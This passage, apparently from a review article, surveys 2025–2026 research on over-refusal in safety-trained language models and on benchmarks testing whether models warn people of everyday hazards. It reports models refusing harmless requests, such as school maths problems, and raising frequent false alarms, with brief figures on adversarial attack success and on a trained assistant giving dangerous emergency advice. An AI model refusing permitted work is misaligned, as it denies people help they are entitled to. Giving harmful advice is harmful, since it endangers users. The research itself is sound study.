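The repair is consistent with an explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. A request for help with a fake testimonial may include the phrase "create a video", and safety training can link that phrase to refusal too. The researchers removed the harmful parts from their training requests and tested what was left. Llama 2 refused 66.9% of these harmless requests after training by the method of Qi's group at Princeton, up from 22.2% before.

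Xue and colleagues then built 248 harmless training examples from such leftovers and compared them with about 22,000 general ones, this time using standard safety training on a Llama 3 model. The model refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the general examples, but only 1.0% with the matched ones. With the matched examples, it still refused 59.2% of harder borderline requests, and attack success rates rose from at most 1.4% to between 2.1% and 8.0%. A few well-chosen examples can evidently reduce over-refusal more than many general ones, though some remained in both this study and Yuan's.

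The wording and position of refusals in the training data also affect how often a model answers harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) moved the stock refusal to different places in the same safe training answers. On one set of harmless but alarming-looking requests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% when the refusal came at the beginning, 58% when it came in the middle and 60% when it came at the end. When they removed the stock phrase and left only the reasons for declining, the model answered 71%. It complied with at most 6% of plainly harmful requests in every version.

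This may help explain DeRTa's over-refusal, since RTO trains the bare word "sorry" at every position without giving a reason. A version that moves from harmful text to an explanation instead would be worth testing. But training a model to stop partway through an answer does not always make it overcautious. After such training, the Gemma 2 model that Zhang and colleagues tested refused 12.8% of the requests in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, down from 14.0% before it.

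### Where refusal sits inside a model

If refusal and over-refusal relied on separate parts of a model, developers could strengthen refusal without increasing over-refusal. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for such parts by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They compared attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token's information separately.

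In one pair of models, copying the MLP weights produced 17 to 27 refusals on sets of 30 harmful requests, while copying the attention weights produced 2 to 10. The most useful block of MLP weights was consistently in layers 8 to 11. But copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests, compared with none after copying the attention weights. A second pair showed no over-refusal, but the researchers tested it on only five harmless requests.

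Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the training method changes how a model computes refusals. They compared standard training, training on written reasoning about safety, and a preference method related to DPO. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after standard or preference training, but built up gradually across the layers after training on reasoning.

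None of the three methods produced refusals that were both spread across many components and easy to correct with small edits while also leaving general ability intact. The methods also differed in how they balanced safety against over-refusal. After training on reasoning, Gemma 2 refused only 0.8% of harmless requests, but a set of adversarial requests succeeded 38.6% of the time. With preference training, that success rate was 3.4%, but the model refused 31.6% of harmless requests.

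## Can a model warn people of dangers they have not asked about?

Models can sometimes warn people of dangers they have not asked about. In *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues found that one of the best models of early 2025 detected roughly two-thirds of everyday dangers in written logs and pictures, but detected only about half consistently. Two newer models handled more than 90% of the cases in a related test. False alarms are the harder problem. The 2025 study did not measure them, and later studies found them to be common.

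### From harmful answers to household accidents

The cipher and refusal papers dealt with danger from the model's own answers. In this work, Yuan and his co-authors ask whether a model could prevent harm unrelated to AI, such as food poisoning or a house fire. They compare the idea to airbags and automatic emergency braking, which act without being told to. A chatbot normally waits for a question, but someone who doesn't know that a wild mushroom may be poisonous has no reason to ask. Yuan's internship at Xiaohongshu had a similar focus.

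In the test, called Proactive Safety Bench (PaSBench), the model receives a log or a few pictures of someone's day, but no question. Suppose a log describes a man who puts a pot on the stove, takes a phone call, picks up his coat and leaves the kitchen. To pass, the model must point out that the stove is still on and explain why that is dangerous.

The task is less spontaneous than the word "proactive" suggests, because the model has standing instructions to act as a "Reminder Agent" that looks for hazards, and to reply "None" if it finds no risk. The instructions don't specify which danger to look for. An ordinary assistant would have to notice the stove while doing something else, such as helping to plan dinner.

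### How the researchers built the test

Three annotators collected 288 safety facts, mainly from Chinese safety books and government websites. The facts cover the home, the outdoors, sport, food, and disasters and emergencies. Each fact had to involve a serious risk that clearly follows from what one person does or fails to do. A second annotator checked every fact, and the team dropped any that the two could not agree on.

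For each fact, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 invented a person and wrote a log of part of that person's day. The logs average 547 words and describe the time, place, surroundings and the person's actions, but no thoughts or feelings. Each log places the dangerous activity among several harmless ones and stops before any harm occurs. For 128 of the facts, the researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce sequences of one to four pictures. Annotators checked the logs and pictures and revised or discarded the faulty ones, leaving 416 samples.

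The researchers tested 36 models, 32 of them on logs and 22 on pictures. Each model saw each sample 16 times, with settings that let its answers vary. GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer identified the intended risk, and a human check of 2,048 judgments put its accuracy at 94.5%. From the 16 runs the researchers calculated three scores:

- The average score is the share of all runs that identified the risk.
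- The best-of-16 score is the share of samples in which at least one run did.
- The worst-of-16 score is the share of samples in which every run did.

### Reliable on some dangers, erratic on others

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models. The table's first two rows give its published results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures | Logs |
|---|---|---|
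| Average over all runs | 71% | 64% |
| Risks caught in all 16 runs | about 55% | about 45% |
| Expected in all 16 runs if every sample were equally hard | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Average on the samples it missed at least once | about 36% | about 35% |

If the model had an independent 71% chance of success on each attempt at a picture sample, it would succeed 16 times in a row on only about 0.4% of samples (0.71¹⁶). It actually did so on about 55%, so its failures must cluster in particular samples. Those 55% contribute 55 points to the average of 71, and the other 45% contribute the remaining 16, so the model caught the danger in that second group only about 36% of the time.

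The abstract's statement that top models "miss 45-55% risks in repeated trials" is easy to misread because the figure includes every risk that a model missed at least once in 16 attempts, even if it caught that risk the other 15 times.

Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 20% on the logs and almost never caught a risk in every one of its 16 runs. On the pictures it averaged around 30%, but with 32 attempts it found 87.5% of the risks at least once. Another 96 attempts raised that only to 91.4%, so it almost never noticed some of the dangers. The best-of-16 score also overstates how useful a model would be as a practical assistant, because a user would not know which of 16 different warnings to believe.

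### Why did the models miss dangers?

Lack of knowledge was not the main reason models failed to warn people. Yuan and colleagues turned 128 of the safety facts into statements and asked models whether each was true, false or uncertain. Every model tested this way accepted and correctly explained more than 80% of the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87%, or 94.5% counting answers in which it knew the fact but objected that it might not always hold. The test was somewhat generous because every statement was true, which favored models inclined to agree.

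The researchers then went back to the runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-nano had failed. They gave each model the relevant safety fact with the log or picture, and asked whether any behaviour violated it. The models now recognised 68% to 93% of the dangers they had missed. On the logs, Gemini recognised the danger in 1,217 of its 1,646 failed runs, or 74%.

Yuan and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. In the main results section, they suggest that the main limit is recalling safety knowledge, not reasoning, because several models without extended reasoning did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In the abstract and conclusion, they blame unstable proactive reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge.

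The data support the abstract's claim that the models mostly had the knowledge and did not apply it consistently. But the experiment cannot show that the failure was in reasoning, because a model that failed to recall the right fact would also improve once the researchers supplied it. To separate the two explanations, they could have given the model the fact without asking about a violation, or asked a pointed question without giving the fact.

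The retest also had no safe scenes for comparison. A model that tends to report a violation whenever asked about one would have corrected many of its earlier failures without understanding the scenes any better.

### Newer models

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced the leading models in the study. The closest evidence on their successors is *DailySafe*, in which Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations with pictures. The user in these conversations asks for help, but not about the danger. In one case, someone cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it, without saying that the board is clean.

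Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each handled the danger properly in about 92% of conversations, and a vague warning did not count. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge and might have favoured its own answers, but GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same, which suggests that any such bias was not decisive. Some recent models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 55%, and a small Qwen model scored 3%.

*DailySafe* also complicates the 2025 conclusion by Yuan and colleagues that most failures came from weak proactive analysis, not poor understanding of images or text. When Deng and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models became safer, one by 30.6 percentage points. People wrote the descriptions and may have made the important details easier to notice, but at least some models evidently failed to extract the evidence from the pictures.

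Other researchers have applied the idea to less immediate harm. In *Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 ordinary requests for practical help to test whether models warn of unintended environmental damage.

### The problem of false alarms

Every PaSBench sample contains a danger, so "None" is always the wrong answer. The model may also list several risks, and the judge is instructed to check only whether the intended one is among them. A model that warned about everything could therefore score very well. A test that measures refusals without checking for over-refusal has a similar problem.

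Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not grade how serious the risks were, so models might annoy users with trivial warnings. They also note that their sequences are short, usually two or three pictures or four to eight log entries. An assistant that watched someone all day would have to pick out the danger from a much larger amount of harmless activity.

*Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, a 2025 paper that Yuan co-wrote with Wang, Liu and colleagues, included harmless cases to catch models that are too cautious about combinations of images and text. *PaSBench-Video*, which he also co-wrote, later applied this kind of check to proactive warnings. Zhao and colleagues collected 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 ordinary ones, and showed them to 13 models in short overlapping windows so that no model could see ahead. For each accident video, people marked when the danger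 first became visible and when the accident began. In the strictest score, a model's first warning had to fall between those moments, at least one second before the accident, and name the right danger.

The highest score was 20.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the videos, but its first warning fell within the right period in only 30.8%. When the first warning was mistimed, it usually came before any danger was visible.

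Models that did better on the strictest score also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. Zhao and colleagues call this relationship almost linear and conclude that the models are reacting to activity in the scene. That is too strong, because a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation between models. The setting also made a large difference. In videos of daily life, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of the dangerous clips and raised a false alarm in 22.7% of the safe ones. In driving videos, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%.

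Even at the daily-life rates, most alarms would be false, because danger is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 clips from a home camera showed a developing accident, the model would give a well-timed first warning in about six of them and raise false alarms in about 225 of the other 990. Speed and cost were also obstacles. The fastest model typically took 3.5 seconds to process each window, but a new window began every 0.3 seconds. Running Claude Opus 4.7 on a single camera would have cost up to $12,000 a day.

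Asking a model directly about danger can make false alarms much more common. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Sports to Safety*, using 2,440 videos of sports accidents and 448 safe ones; their corresponding author, Wenxuan Wang, also co-wrote the PaSBench paper. They stopped each accident video at the first visible sign of trouble and each safe video at its most vigorous moment. Asked whether there was any danger, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 reported some in 88% of the accident videos and 88% of the safe ones, so its answers did not distinguish between them. When the researchers asked it only to describe the situation and what mattered most, it reported danger in 59% of the accident videos and 13% of the safe ones, missing more accidents but distinguishing them from safe play far better. Yuan's retest also asked directly about a danger, which is a good reason to be cautious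 about its high recovery rates.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what is at stake. *PRISM*, a 2026 paper on assistants that offer help unasked, proposes that an assistant should intervene only when the estimated probability that the user will accept its help passes a threshold based on the costs of both kinds of mistake. Applied to danger, the simplest rule of this kind is to warn when:

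probability of danger > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a fire is 99 times as bad as a needless warning, the assistant should speak up whenever the chance of a fire is above 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should warn only when danger is more likely than not. A benchmark that does not grade severity cannot test whether a model makes this distinction. Other research on proactive assistants, including *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), already measures false alarms.

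### Can training help?

Yuan and colleagues suggest two main remedies. One is to have a model propose possible risks and then check each against the scene, which could reduce false alarms. The other is to reward correct reminders through reinforcement learning. A model trained this way would probably learn to warn too often if its training data, like PaSBench, contained only dangerous scenes.

In *PReMind*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an assistant on both safe and dangerous scenes, penalising needless warnings. The assistant has to combine a visible hazard with a stored fact about the person, such as a medical condition. Training raised the share of cases in which a 4-billion-parameter model did both properly from 12.9% to 28.6%.

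The first phase of training also made the model more likely to give stock advice. The model told people to stay still in 20.5% of emergencies that did not call for it, up from 1.8% before training. In a second phase, the researchers penalised stock advice and rewarded the model for suggesting actions that suited the scene. Afterwards, 8.7% of its emergency answers still contained an instruction likely to cause death or serious injury or to obstruct lifesaving care, down from 12.2% after the first phase.
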